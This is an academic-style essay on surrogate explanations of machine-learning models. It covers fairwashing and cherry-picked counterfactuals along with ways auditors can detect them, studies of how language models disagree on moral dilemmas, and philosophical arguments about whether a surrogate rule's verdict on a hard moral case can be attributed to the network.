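They repeated it for 300 values of the limit ε (here a limit on unfairness, not an error tolerance) and for four definitions of unfairness. The simplest is the difference between two groups' rates of positive verdicts. The table gives the fidelity of logistic regressions that were at least 50% less unfair than the model they explained, whichever complex model and definition the researchers used.

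| Dataset | Groups compared | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Income | women and men | above 92% |
| Bank marketing | people aged 30–60 and others | above 96% |
| COMPAS | African-Americans and Caucasians | above 81% |
| Credit-card default | women and men | above 90% |

Surrogates with no limit on unfairness had only slightly higher fidelity than the fairwashed ones on all four datasets, so the lower figure for COMPAS doesn't mean that fairwashing failed there.

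Fairwashing requires little loss of fidelity. Suppose a lender's model approves 250 of 500 men (50%) and 170 of 500 women (34%), a gap of 16 percentage points. A surrogate that copies every decision, except that it approves 40 of the women the model rejected, has a gap of 8 points, half the model's, and a fidelity of 96%.

The fairwashed surrogates had about the same fidelity and unfairness on people outside the group used to build them as on people within it. They often remained faithful to other models too, as the logistic regression with 95% fidelity did. A company could therefore replace its model and keep using the old explanation. Aïvodji and colleagues conclude that an auditor can't rely on a drop in fidelity to expose fairwashing.

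Whoever chooses the surrogate can thus choose some of its verdicts. The need for fidelity limits how many, but with 1,000 test cases, reversing a rule list's verdict on one act lowers its fidelity by at most a tenth of a percentage point. An exception written for one act might look suspicious, but an analyst could instead run the extraction many times and publish a natural-looking list that gives the preferred verdict.

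An auditor who can run the network can measure unfairness directly from its decisions, without the surrogate. An auditor without that access can still ask how widely unfairness varies among the surrogates the provider could have chosen. Aïvodji and colleagues computed the lowest and highest unfairness among surrogates at each level of fidelity. The range was wider for the income data than for COMPAS, so a surrogate that appears fair is weaker evidence of the network's fairness on the income data.

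### Detecting a selective choice

One proposed test compares a surrogate's fidelity across groups. It would work in the lending example, where the surrogate matches the model on all the men but only 92% of the women. But the lender could choose a surrogate that approves 20 fewer men and 20 more women than the model does, which keeps the approval gap at eight points and makes fidelity 96% in both groups. The auditor would then have to notice that the mismatches favour women and count against men. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, also note that some difference between groups is unavoidable whenever a surrogate is imperfect, so a difference alone doesn't prove manipulation.

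In their own study, from January 2026, Hinns and colleagues examine explanations of single decisions. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different decision. For example, a lender might tell a rejected applicant that earning €10,000 more and working two more years would have been enough for approval, when being male would also have been enough. Both statements are true, and the lender can choose which one to give. Hinns and colleagues call an explanation cherry-picked if another one ranks higher by the provider's real criterion.

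Researchers tested how easily an auditor could catch a provider who secretly avoids explanations that mention sex, relationship or marital status. The provider claims to prefer explanations that change the fewest features. With full access to the stated procedure, the auditor found nothing wrong in the first ten cases. Among the first 100, eight explanations were worse than the stated criterion allowed. In a larger test, the researchers varied the random seeds and compared 100 pairs of runs with and without the secret restriction. In 25 pairs, the restricted explanations changed fewer features on average than the unrestricted ones, so they looked better by the provider's stated criterion.

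*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, January 2026) reports more success with a different kind of explanation, one that lists the features most important to a prediction. The paper's test, AXE, measures how well someone can recover the model's predictions from similar cases using only the listed features. If a lender's model relies on sex but the explanation lists only income, someone using income alone will recover the predictions poorly. AXE detected one known fairwashing attack every time.

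Cherry-picked counterfactuals are true, unlike the explanations produced by the attack that AXE detects. A surrogate chosen for its verdicts is more like the cherry-picked counterfactuals, because it has the fidelity its provider reports. An auditor can repeat the extraction and confirm the score, but can't tell how many other surrogates the provider discarded. Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend limiting the provider's choices in advance, through shared standards for each industry and declared random seeds. For a surrogate, the analyst would have to commit to the class of models, the test cases and the seeds before seeing any verdict on the disputed case.

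## Do models disagree most on hard moral cases?

The worst-case calculations for surrogates assumed that the misses all fall on hard moral cases. Nobody seems to have established whether equally accurate models disagree most on such cases. Comparisons of language models suggest that they disagree more where people disagree. But some models agree closely on dilemmas that divide people, and models can also conflict on cases people find easy.

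### The missing test

To test directly whether models disagree most on hard cases, a researcher could train many classifiers on a large set of labelled moral judgements, using different random seeds. They would keep the classifiers within the error tolerance and compute ambiguity separately for easy and hard cases. People would have to decide which cases are hard, for instance by how evenly a panel splits on them, because using the models' own disagreement would make the test circular.

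No one appears to have published such a test on moral judgements as of December 2026, although several large collections of these judgements exist. The Norm Bank, the data behind the moral-judgement system Delphi, contains crowdsourced judgements of everyday situations. The Moral Machine experiment collected people's choices in dilemmas about self-driving cars, and Scruples collected verdicts on personal anecdotes from Reddit. The best-known collection, ETHICS, would be a poor choice because it would supply few hard cases. *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Ethical Ambiguity* (2024) points out that it consists of clear-cut situations.

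### Classifiers that differ only in chance

In the closest experiment, *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024), Gomez, Machado and colleagues fine-tuned one language model 40 times to detect toxic statements, changing only the random seed. They kept the 35 versions that were about as accurate as a reference model. These versions gave conflicting verdicts on 34% of the statements in a large dataset. The share was 38% for statements about race and 20% for misogynistic or misandrist ones.

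In two of the datasets, several annotators labelled each statement, and the models often disagreed about statements on which every annotator agreed. The models may still disagree more often about statements that divide people. The result probably applies to moral classifiers to some extent, since toxicity labels also record people's judgements.

An earlier experiment on emotions gives some support to the opposite view, that models disagree where people do. In *SeedBERT*, Sampath, Lin and Morency (2022) had five people name the main emotion in each of 500 clips from film reviews, and the five often disagreed. The researchers then trained a group of networks on a single merged label per clip, varying only the random starting weights of the last layer. In the paper's example, the networks' answers were spread over the emotions much as the annotators' answers were. Sampath and colleagues suggest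 that each random start can stand in for a different annotator. But the networks' majority vote was right on only 31% of clips, so much of the spread may have been ordinary error.

### Five language models and 100 scenarios

Most other evidence comes from comparing finished language models. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, April 2026) compared how Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5 judged 100 moral scenarios. The scenarios included trolley problems, in which killing one person would save several, harmless violations of taboos, and policy disputes. Each model answered every scenario three times with its reasoning mode on and three times with it off or at its lowest setting, and the majority answer in each setting counted as its verdict. With reasoning off or at its lowest setting, all five models agreed on 79 scenarios and disagreed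 on the other 21.

Madur measured agreement by Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The observed disagreement is the share of pairs of models that give different verdicts on the same scenario. The expected disagreement is what that share would be if someone shuffled the verdicts at random across all the scenarios. Alpha is 1 if the models always agree, 0 if they agree as often as chance predicts, and negative if they agree less often than that.

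Alpha was 0.78 over all 100 scenarios and 0.08 over the 21 disputed ones. On the disputed scenarios, an average of 5.4 of the ten pairs of models agreed, so the observed disagreement was 46%. Chance would have produced about 50% disagreement, so alpha is 1 − 46/50, or 0.08.

This contrast results partly from how the disputed set was defined, as Madur acknowledges, because it consists of scenarios on which the models disagreed. When five models disagree over two possible verdicts, they split either four to one, which leaves six pairs in agreement, or three to two, which leaves four. The average therefore had to be between 4 and 6, and alpha could not have been much above 0.2. An average of 5.4 implies that about 15 of the 21 scenarios had a single dissenter and about six were split three to two.

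The content of the disputed scenarios is better evidence. They include pushing a person in front of the trolley, torturing a suspect to find a bomb, editing the genes of embryos and using autonomous weapons, all of which moral philosophers treat as contested. But Madur wrote the scenarios and collected no human verdicts on them, so there is no independent measure of how hard they are. Agreement on the other 79 scenarios may also be inflated, since the models' training data almost certainly includes the standard answers to familiar dilemmas.

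The disputes mostly reflect stable differences between the models. Each model's verdict varied across its three repeats on at most seven of the 100 scenarios, although three of the five models ran at a setting meant to remove random variation. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that some older models were less consistent on 2,939 dilemmas from Reddit, and that a model's consistency across repeats helped to predict whether small changes to a dilemma would reverse its verdict. Asking one model the same question several times can therefore give some warning of an unstable verdict, but it will not reveal a conflict between two models that each answer consistently.

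With reasoning on, the average number of agreeing pairs on the 21 disputed scenarios rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of ten, and alpha rose to 0.23. Agreement rose on ten of these scenarios, fell on four and stayed the same on seven. Some of this rise would be likely even if reasoning changed verdicts at random, because each disputed scenario began with at most six agreeing pairs, leaving more room for agreement to rise than to fall. On the 79 unanimous scenarios, agreement could not rise, and it fell on four. Across all scenarios, alpha hardly changed, from 0.78 to 0.79.

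Madur treats the improvement as tentative because it would not remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons in the study. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) reports the opposite effect on 27 trolley problems, where asking for explicit reasoning often made the models diverge more.

### When people decide which cases are hard

Other researchers have compared models on cases whose difficulty doesn't depend on the models' answers. *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) used 10,826 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were at fault. In one post, a woman refused to go into a shop to buy emergency contraception for her socially anxious sister. Of seven models, two blamed the woman, two blamed her sister, two blamed neither and one blamed both.

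That post was unusually divisive, and on most dilemmas three to five of the seven models agreed. For the two most common verdicts, the share of Reddit users who gave a verdict rose with the number of models that gave it. This is fairly direct evidence that models split more often where people do. After correcting for chance, though, agreement between models was low, with an alpha of 0.31 between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and negative values for some other pairs. This was partly because some of these older models strongly favored certain verdicts, largely regardless of the dilemma. Llama 2 blamed the poster in 79% of cases, whereas the top-rated Reddit comment did so in 17%.

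Some models agree even where the right answer is unclear. In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023), Scherrer, Shi and colleagues tested 28 language models on 687 low-ambiguity scenarios and 680 high-ambiguity ones. In the first group, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian, annotators confirmed that one action was clearly better. In the second, such as whether to help a dying mother who asks for assisted suicide, both actions were open to moral objection. Most models chose the common-sense action in the clear scenarios and were uncertain in the ambiguous ones.

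But four commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had clear and similar preferences in the ambiguous scenarios. Scherrer and colleagues estimated the probability that each model would choose the first action in each scenario, and the correlation between any two of the four models was at least 0.75. All four, for instance, strongly preferred to refuse the mother's request. Scherrer and colleagues suspect that the companies instilled such preferences when they trained the models on human feedback.

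More recent models show the same tendency. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,618 dilemmas with an average of 32 human verdicts each. It asked each model for as many verdicts on each dilemma as people had given, then compared the share of "acceptable" answers. The models' shares were close to the human shares where nearly everyone agreed. Where people were almost evenly split, models often gave the same verdict nearly every time, usually "acceptable".

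Russo and colleagues also drew answers at random from a panel of different models. On the most divisive dilemmas, the panel's share of "acceptable" answers differed from people's by about 30 percentage points on average. If people are evenly split on a dilemma, a gap of that size means that about 80% of the panel's answers agreed. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) reports a similar result for choices between patients who need a transplant. In several contested cases, most models preferred the patient whom only a minority of people had chosen.

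The models closest to equal accuracy are those tested by Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*. The researchers picked 500 items from ETHICS that seemed to require moral judgement and had three people relabel each one. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority label on 88.3% to 88.9% of the items. Each model therefore differed from the majority on about 11%, and two models could have disagreed with each other on as many as 23%. Pairs disagreed on only about 9%. Since each item has two possible verdicts, a pair must have differed from the majority together on about 7% of the items, more than half of the items on which each model did so.

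At least one of these shared departures was on an item the annotators agreed on. In it, a man says he deserves to have a customer advertise him well because he sold the customer a nice truck. All three annotators thought this reasonable, and all three of these models thought it unreasonable. Some smaller models were more inclined to accept it, so the models disagreed despite the annotators' agreement.

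Models often disagree when values conflict. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated over 300,000 requests that force a model to favour one value over another. In one, a user wants a paragraph promising the company's board, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs. Zhang and colleagues scored twelve models' replies by how strongly each reply favoured either value. At least two models differed significantly on more than 220,000 of the requests, and most of the models diverged on more than 70,000. But every request was meant to contain a conflict, so these figures can't be compared with disagreement on easy requests.

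None of these groups of models is a Rashomon set. Companies trained them on different data, with different designs and different policies about what a model should say. If two of them disagree about assisted suicide, the reason may be a company's policy rather than a lack of evidence in shared training data. Models from the same company are somewhat more comparable, but they also disagree. Zhang and colleagues found over 26,000 requests on which five OpenAI models disagreed strongly, although OpenAI trains its models to follow a single published set of guidelines. But the five differ in size and training, so we can't use their disagreement to estimate how much equally accurate models trained on the same judgements would disagree.

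### What accuracy means for a moral classifier

Labels in moral data record what some people thought of an act, whereas labels in loan data record whether someone repaid. Two moral classifiers are therefore equally accurate if they match the annotators' verdicts equally well, and neither has to be close to the moral truth, if there is one. Different annotators could change which models count as equally good. Machidon and colleagues drew their annotators from a pool of five people with a broadly Central European background, and they describe the majority label as a point of comparison rather than the correct answer.

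Annotators also disagree with one another. In Machidon and colleagues' study, two annotators gave the same verdict on 88% of items, about as often as the best models matched the majority. Agreement is lower on harder material. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three people judged 100 everyday dilemmas, and any two of them agreed on the better decision only about two-thirds of the time. They agreed almost perfectly on what would benefit the person described, so their disagreement came from the moral question rather than from misunderstanding the story.

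Labels are least reliable on hard cases because people disagree about them. Suppose 55% of a population would call an act wrong, and a dataset labels it by the majority verdict of three people drawn at random. The label will be "wrong" only 57% of the time. A classifier that always gave the population's majority verdict would be marked as mistaken on 43% of such acts.

The table extends this example under two assumptions: acts of one kind make up a tenth of all cases, and reversing the verdict on some of them leaves all other verdicts unchanged. The last column gives the average share of these acts whose verdict a competing model could reverse before its overall error rose by one percentage point.

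| People who would call the act wrong | Chance that the panel's label is "wrong" | Verdicts reversible within a one-point tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99% | 10% |
| 70% | 78% | 18% |
| 55% | 57% | 67% |
| 50% | 50% | all |

The direct test would probably find more ambiguity on hard moral cases than on easy ones, because a model's measured accuracy changes little whichever side it picks. Arithmetic alone can't confirm this, since it shows how much disagreement the tolerance allows, not how much training actually produces. Classifiers with the same design and data might all settle on the same side of a 55–45 question, as the four commercial models did on many ambiguous scenarios.

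Better training methods may not help if the labels are the problem. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) looks at posts on the boundary between hate speech and merely offensive language. It compares a model trained on majority labels, one trained on the spread of annotators' labels and one with a separate output for each annotator. None of them was accurate on the posts the annotators disagreed on. When two annotators labelled a post differently, they still highlighted much the same words as evidence 73% of the time, so they seem to have noticed the same things but disagreed about what counts as hate speech.

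*Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) warns that a classifier trained on merged labels can appear highly accurate while hiding such differences. The paper instead adds a network layer that learns how each annotator differs from the others, which substantially improved predictions of individual annotators' labels. Two classifiers of this kind are equally accurate if they predict the annotators' separate labels equally well. An act that the annotators disagree about then has no single correct label, and a researcher would have to count disagreements between the models separately for each annotator.

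## Is a surrogate's verdict on a hard moral case the network's?

When two equally faithful surrogates give conflicting verdicts on a disputed act, running the act through the network shows which verdict the network gives. It doesn't show what principle, if any, lies behind that verdict, and the check is impossible for acts that nobody can run through the network.

### A broken promise

Suppose Mara has promised to help her brother move house at noon. On the way she meets a neighbour who has cut a finger and feels faint, so she phones her brother to cancel and stays with the neighbour. She breaks a promise to prevent a small harm, and people may well disagree about whether that was wrong.

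Suppose also that a network has classified 1,000 other acts and an analyst has extracted two short rules from its verdicts. The life rule classifies an act as wrong if it breaks a promise, unless it saves a life. The harm rule classifies an act as wrong if it breaks a promise, unless it prevents harm to someone.

| Acts | Number | Network | Life rule | Harm rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break no promise | 500 | not wrong | not wrong | not wrong |
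| Break a promise and prevent no harm | 420 | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Break a promise to save a life | 40 | not wrong | not wrong | not wrong |
| Break a promise to prevent a small harm | 40 | wrong on 20, not wrong on 20 | wrong | not wrong |

Each rule differs from the network on 20 acts, so both have a fidelity of 98%. They contradict each other on all 40 acts in the last row and on Mara's act.

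### The argument from equal fidelity

The case against reading either rule's verdict as the network's has four premises:

1. The life rule and the harm rule are equally faithful to the network.
2. They give opposite verdicts on Mara's act, and the network gives only one.
3. Fidelity is the analyst's only reason for treating either rule's verdict as the network's.
4. Equal fidelity is an equally good reason for both verdicts, so it can't favour one of them.

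The analyst therefore isn't entitled to report either verdict as the network's. One of the two rules must match the network, but the analyst can't tell from the evidence which one does.

The first premise only needs to hold approximately. If the fidelities were 98.0% and 97.9%, the difference would come from a single act in 1,000, which might have nothing to do with promises. It also doesn't matter whether anyone has extracted the harm rule, because it fits the network's verdicts as well as the life rule does either way.

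The third premise is easier to attack, because an analyst may have other evidence. Brevity is poor evidence, since being easier to read doesn't make a rule more likely to match the network. Fidelity on similar acts is much better evidence. If the harm rule had matched the network on 30 of the 40 acts in the last row and the life rule on only ten, the analyst would have had reason to trust the harm rule about Mara, whatever the overall scores. Here each rule matches on 20, so the tie remains.

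### What running the case settles

The obvious reply is that the analyst can run Mara's act through the network. If the output is "not wrong", that is the network's verdict, and the argument no longer applies to it because the analyst has better evidence than the surrogate's fidelity.

The harm rule gave the same verdict as the network on Mara's act, but that doesn't show that the network reached it for the same reason. Suppose the analyst deletes the phone call from the description and the network's output changes to "wrong". Looking again at the 40 similar acts, the analyst finds that the network's verdict was "not wrong" on the 20 where the person gave warning and "wrong" on the 20 where the person didn't. The harm rule ignores warnings, so it would still have output "not wrong" if Mara had failed to turn up without calling, while the network would have output "wrong".

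The philosopher Marcello Guarini had a similar problem with a tiny but real network. In *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences* (2013), he trained it to classify short descriptions, such as "Jill kills Jack to make money", as permissible or impermissible. Some of the cases came from a debate about abortion, in which Judith Thomson had compared pregnancy after rape to waking up connected to a violinist who will die without the use of your kidneys. Guarini trained the network to classify letting someone die to escape such a burden as permissible, but killing someone to escape it as impermissible.

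The verdict "impermissible" on the killing cases fits at least two principles. Killing may count against the act and freedom from the burden may count in its favour, with killing outweighing freedom. Or the combination may count against the act, with neither part contributing separately. In a companion paper, Guarini tried to decide between these principles with further runs. The network classified "Jill kills Jack", with no motive or consequence, as impermissible. When a blank replaced the verb and the only consequence was freedom from the burden, it classified the case as permissible.

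Guarini also examined the values of the network's 24 hidden units, which lie between its input and output. In general, killing moved a case towards the impermissible cases, and escape from a burden moved it towards the permissible ones. One killing case was closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones, although the network's output was "impermissible". Guarini argues that this is hard to explain if killing to escape a burden counts only as an indivisible whole.

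The evidence favours separate contributions but doesn't prove them. The network was never trained on the blank, so its output there may reveal little about how it handles ordinary cases. Which cases count as close also depends on the distance measure, and Guarini accepts that another measure might give different results. A single run was enough to get the network's verdict, but finding the principle took specially designed inputs and access to the hidden units, even for a network this small.

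Some acts can't be entered into a network. Guarini's, for example, accepts only descriptions in which Jack or Jill kills the other or allows the other to die, which excludes Mara's broken promise. A reader could still take a rule extracted from that network, such as "acts done out of revenge are wrong", and apply it to promises, but there would be no network verdict for the answer to match. In other cases the network would give a verdict, but nobody can obtain it, for instance because the owner has withdrawn the network. The argument from equal fidelity then applies in full.

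A run also shows only the current network's verdict. If the owner retrains the network from a different random seed, the verdict on Mara may change, as many verdicts did among the toxicity classifiers that Gomez and colleagues compared.

### A surrogate as a hypothesis

On a modest view, a surrogate is only a hypothesis about the network. The life rule predicts "wrong" for Mara's act and the harm rule predicts "not wrong", but neither prediction can be taken as the network's verdict until someone runs the network on the case. The conflict is useful on this view because the analyst can use it to choose which case to run next. After finding that the phone call matters, the analyst can propose a third rule: an act is wrong if it breaks a promise, unless it saves a life or prevents harm after a warning. This rule matches the network on all 1,000 acts.

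A critic may object that this makes surrogates useless. Where the analyst can run the case, the surrogate adds nothing to the verdict, and where the analyst can't, the hypothesis remains untested. The second half of this objection is too strong, because tests on similar cases do support a prediction. Suppose the analyst tries the third rule on 100 new acts that break a promise to prevent a small harm, and it matches the network every time. If its true rate of misses on such acts were 3% or more, a run of 100 matches would have a probability of at most

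0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

So the analyst can be fairly confident that the rule gets fewer than 3% of such acts wrong. That is a good reason to use it for Mara's act once the network is gone, provided that her act resembles the 100. The life rule and the harm rule have no such support, since each was wrong on half of the acts most like hers. The view therefore works well for verdicts. But it relies on tests of similar cases instead of overall fidelity, and for an unusual dilemma there may be too few similar cases to test.

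### Surrogates as idealisations

Scientists often learn from models they know to be false, and some philosophers think surrogates can help in the same way. The ideal gas law treats gas molecules as if they didn't interact. They do, but at low pressure and high temperature the interactions hardly affect how pressure, volume and temperature are related. Leaving them out makes the law simpler and shows that they don't matter much under those conditions. Philosophers call such a deliberate distortion an idealisation.

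Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, uses this comparison to answer critics who regard surrogate explanations as mere rationalisations. The critics argue that a surrogate can't provide much understanding because it computes something different from the network and sometimes gives a different output. Fleisher accepts that surrogates differ in both ways but rejects the conclusion, since the ideal gas law also works differently from a real gas and sometimes gives the wrong answer. The main example is LIME, a method that fits a simple linear equation to a model's behaviour around one case. The equation sets the influence of unimportant features to zero, much as the gas law ignores interactions between molecules.

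On this view, the analyst learns something true from both the life rule and the harm rule, which is that the network treats a broken promise as wrong by default and makes an exception for saving a life. Both rules go wrong about small harms, but an analyst who knows this can still use them, just as physicists use the ideal gas law knowing that it fails at high pressure. An analyst could publish either rule with a warning that it is unreliable when someone prevents a small harm by breaking a promise.

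But Mara's act falls exactly there. An idealisation may err in details that don't matter to the question, but the question here is the verdict on this act. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, describes a distortion that did matter. In 2021 a Dutch health institute built a model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the institute assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only five kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. It later removed the assumption because it put disproportionate blame on farms.

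Sullivan proposes several tests for telling a successful idealisation from a deceptive one. The simplest requires the surrogate to give the same output as the original model on every input. A weaker version requires this only with a probability above some threshold. Both of Mara's rules fail the strict version but pass the weaker one at a threshold of 95%. Neither version checks whether the surrogate uses the features that matter. Sullivan adapts a test for this from the philosopher Michael Strevens, which removes the features that the surrogate treats as irrelevant and checks whether the original model's output stays the same.

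The harm rule fails this last test on Mara's act, because removing the phone call changes the network's verdict. It passes on an act that saves a life if the network's verdict on that act is the same with or without a warning. So the same surrogate can be a good idealisation for one act and a bad one for another. Sullivan suggests that an explanation may have to pass both kinds of test, and judges that leading methods, including LIME, often fall short. In one comparison Sullivan cites, the best method agreed with the original model only about 85% of the time.

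A surrogate can also follow a network closely and still lose all of the network's accuracy advantage over a simple model. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a network to predict medical insurance costs and then fitted a linear surrogate to the network's predictions. The surrogate reproduced 92% of the variation in those predictions. But it accounted for only 67% of the variation in the actual costs, compared with 87% for the network and 78% for a linear model trained directly on the costs.

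Fleisher sets a stricter standard for surrogates used to give moral reasons for a decision. If a bank tells a refused applicant that their income was too low, that has to be what actually drove the refusal. The same standard seems right for Mara. Telling her brother that the network excused her because she prevented harm would leave out the phone call, without which the verdict would have been different. Fleisher also concedes that explanation methods often disagree with one another, and in a later talk, *Explainable AI, Disagreement, and Idealization* (2023), counts this among their biggest problems. The idealisation view is a good defence of surrogates as descriptions of how a network usually behaves, but it doesn't support quoting one of them on a case where equally good surrogates conflict.

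### Attributing only what the surrogates share

Another response is to attribute a verdict to the network only if all its good surrogates give that verdict. This resembles supervaluationism, a philosophical theory of vague words. For example, the way people use the word "bald" fits several precise cut-offs for how few hairs make a man bald. Supervaluationists hold that "he is bald" is true if it is true on every acceptable cut-off, false if it is false on every one, and neither if the cut-offs conflict.

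For the two rules, this means the network classifies pointless promise-breaking as wrong and breaking a promise to save a life as not wrong. The analyst attributes no verdict on Mara's act to the network. This keeps the attribution from depending on which surrogate the analyst happened to extract or which one a company would prefer to publish.

The comparison is limited because the network has a verdict on Mara's act, which a single run reveals, whereas supervaluationists hold that no hidden cut-off settles a borderline case of baldness. Disagreement between the surrogates therefore shows only that the analyst doesn't know the verdict. Agreement can mislead too, because the surrogates may all be wrong about the same cases.

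The rule can also leave an analyst with little to say. Suppose 20 surrogates each have a fidelity of 95%, and their misses fall independently. They all match the network on a share of cases equal to

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

The analyst would have to withhold a verdict on the remaining 64%, although any single surrogate would have been right 95% of the time.

The view is more promising for reasons than for verdicts, because running the network shows its verdict but not its reason. Here too, it may be safest to report what the surrogates share. Both the life rule and the harm rule count breaking a promise against an act and saving a life in its favour, although they differ on small harms.

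Some evidence suggests that this shared content can grow. In *Can we Agree?*, Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023) trained several good models on each of five datasets, on topics such as heart disease and credit, and compared which features seemed most important to each model's predictions. These features varied a lot between models trained on fewer than 128 cases, but became more alike as the number of cases grew. The models were trained on data and were not surrogates of one network, so the result applies only partly here. More test acts would help an analyst notice that the phone call matters, but they wouldn't make the life rule and the harm rule agree, because neither rule includes the phone call.

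### Networks without a settled judgment

All three views so far assume that the network has a judgment for the surrogate to match. Someone may doubt this if the verdict depends on morally irrelevant details. Wallach (2007), in *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)*, describes this weakness in Guarini's first moral network (2006). Guarini trained it on 22 cases and tested it on 38 more, which it classified fairly well. But unless the training cases treated Jack and Jill exactly alike, the network could acquire a bias for or against one sex, and swapping the names might then change the verdict.

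If so, the network has one verdict on Jack's act and another on Jill's, but none on the kind of act they both performed. The study of Reddit dilemmas found that small changes of wording can have similar effects in language models. Suppose the network's verdict is "not wrong" when the description begins with Mara's neighbour and "wrong" when it begins with her brother. Two surrogates that disagree about Mara may then each match the network on one description, and it would be a mistake to ask which of them reproduces the network's verdict on what she did.

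A defender of surrogates can reply that a network with fixed weights and no random step still gives a definite output for each description. A surrogate can copy these outputs with a rule such as "wrong if the description begins with the brother". This rule would be absurd as a moral principle, but it would describe the network correctly and be very useful to an auditor. So a surrogate still has something to copy when the verdicts are unstable, but the instability shows that it isn't a judgment about the act.

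Rewording a case is a better test of whether a network has its own verdict than retraining from another seed, because rewording leaves the network the same. Retraining produces a different network, and if that network disagrees with the first, the first may still have a verdict of its own. Similarly, a person who would have held different moral views if raised elsewhere still has moral views.

An analyst could write 20 descriptions of Mara's act that differ only in wording and run them all. If 19 give "not wrong", it seems reasonable to call that the network's judgment. If 11 do, the analyst should report the split instead. Anyone who wants a cut-off between 11 and 19 will have to choose and defend one. Repeating the same wording, as in Madur's five-model study, wouldn't reveal a split between wordings.

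### Can ethics be written as rules?

The conflict between the life rule and the harm rule may look like evidence for Aristotle's view that generalisations about how to act hold only for the most part. McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, develops this view into the claim that nobody can codify a mature moral outlook. However carefully people write down their principles, they will meet cases where applying the principles mechanically strikes them as wrong. On McDowell's account, they need not have changed their minds, because no formula had fully captured what they thought.

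Promises are a standard example. In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000) imagine someone who learns that an act broke a promise and judges it wrong, then learns that it saved a life and judges it right, and finally learns that many more lives were lost as a result and judges it wrong again. The rule that breaking a promise is wrong unless it saves a life gives the same judgments as this person in the first two steps but not the third. One could add an exception for cases where more lives are lost as a result, but further facts might then call for another exception.

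The fact that several short rules fit the network equally well doesn't prove that no rule fits it exactly. In the example, the third rule, with its clause about warnings, matches all 1,000 verdicts. Even if no readable rule did, a network with fixed weights is itself a computable procedure, which turns each input into a verdict by a finite series of arithmetical steps. Guarini's later network shows how concrete this can be. It accepts two choices of agent, two actions, six motives and eight consequences. If motives and consequences can occur in any combination and their order is ignored, there are

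2 × 2 × 2⁶ × 2⁸ = 65,536

possible descriptions. A computer could run them all and print the complete list of verdicts, which would describe the network's behaviour on these inputs without error.

Such a list would codify the verdicts of one small network, so it wouldn't refute McDowell, whose claim is about the outlook of a good moral judge. To refute that claim, a network would have to match such a judge on every case, including those nobody has thought of yet, and no finite test could establish that. McDowell makes a related point with Wittgenstein's example of a pupil who is told to keep adding 2, writes the correct numbers up to 1,000, and then continues with 1,004 and 1,008. The pupil's correct answers were compatible with more than one way of continuing. Likewise, the network's verdicts on 1,000 test acts are compatible with many rules that disagree about the next act.

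This uncertainty is limited for a network, though, because its weights determine its output for every further input. McDowell allows that a physical mechanism could support predictions of what a person will do next, but he thinks it wouldn't explain what makes the next step correct, or what it is for the person to see that step as going on in the same way. An analyst doesn't need that explanation to predict a network, but can't learn from the weights whether Mara acted wrongly.

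McDowell's discussion of hard cases also bears on how to interpret conflicting surrogates. A case is hard in his sense if people disagree about whether a concept such as "wrong" applies and no argument settles it. McDowell holds that a person may see the right answer to such a case without being able to prove it from a rule. He therefore rejects the assumption, which many people make, that either someone could in principle state a rule that decides the case or there is no right answer. The conflict between the life rule and the harm rule is consistent with both positions, because it shows that two short rules fail on such cases, which both McDowell and an opponent looking for a better rule would expect.

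The philosopher Jonathan Dancy, a leading particularist, brought neural networks into this debate. Particularists doubt that moral judgment depends on general principles. Jackson, Pettit and Smith had asked how, on such a view, anyone could learn the difference between right and wrong from a limited number of examples. Dancy suggested that neural networks might show how to learn it without moral rules. Guarini's networks were partly a test of this suggestion. They follow rules of arithmetic, but nobody programmed them with a rule about killing. As Wallach reports, the 2006 network couldn't produce a principle or a rationale for its verdicts.

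Guarini nevertheless thinks that principles of a weaker kind describe the later network well. A total standard, such as "killing is wrong" without exceptions, settles the verdict whenever it applies. Under a contributory standard, a feature only counts for or against an act, and other features may outweigh it. The weaker form of this standard doesn't fix how much the feature counts. In the later network, killing seemed to count against an act by different amounts in different cases. This is only modest evidence against Dancy, because Guarini chose the features and labels, and a network trained on real moral problems might be harder to describe. But it shows that a network can learn from examples without explicit rules and still behave in a way that rules describe.

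A person may still be unable to use those rules. Guarini's earlier paper *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* relies on the idea of a surveyable standard, one of limited length and complexity. In the companion paper, Guarini explains that a standard is surveyable if a person could use it as a premise in deciding what to do. A true principle may have too many exceptions for anyone to use it this way. The list of 65,536 verdicts is an extreme case because, though exact, it gives a person no principle to reason with. *Rules*, a paper on moral knowledge and neural networks, similarly argues that no living creature could find and apply the relevant rules among so many in the time it has to act.

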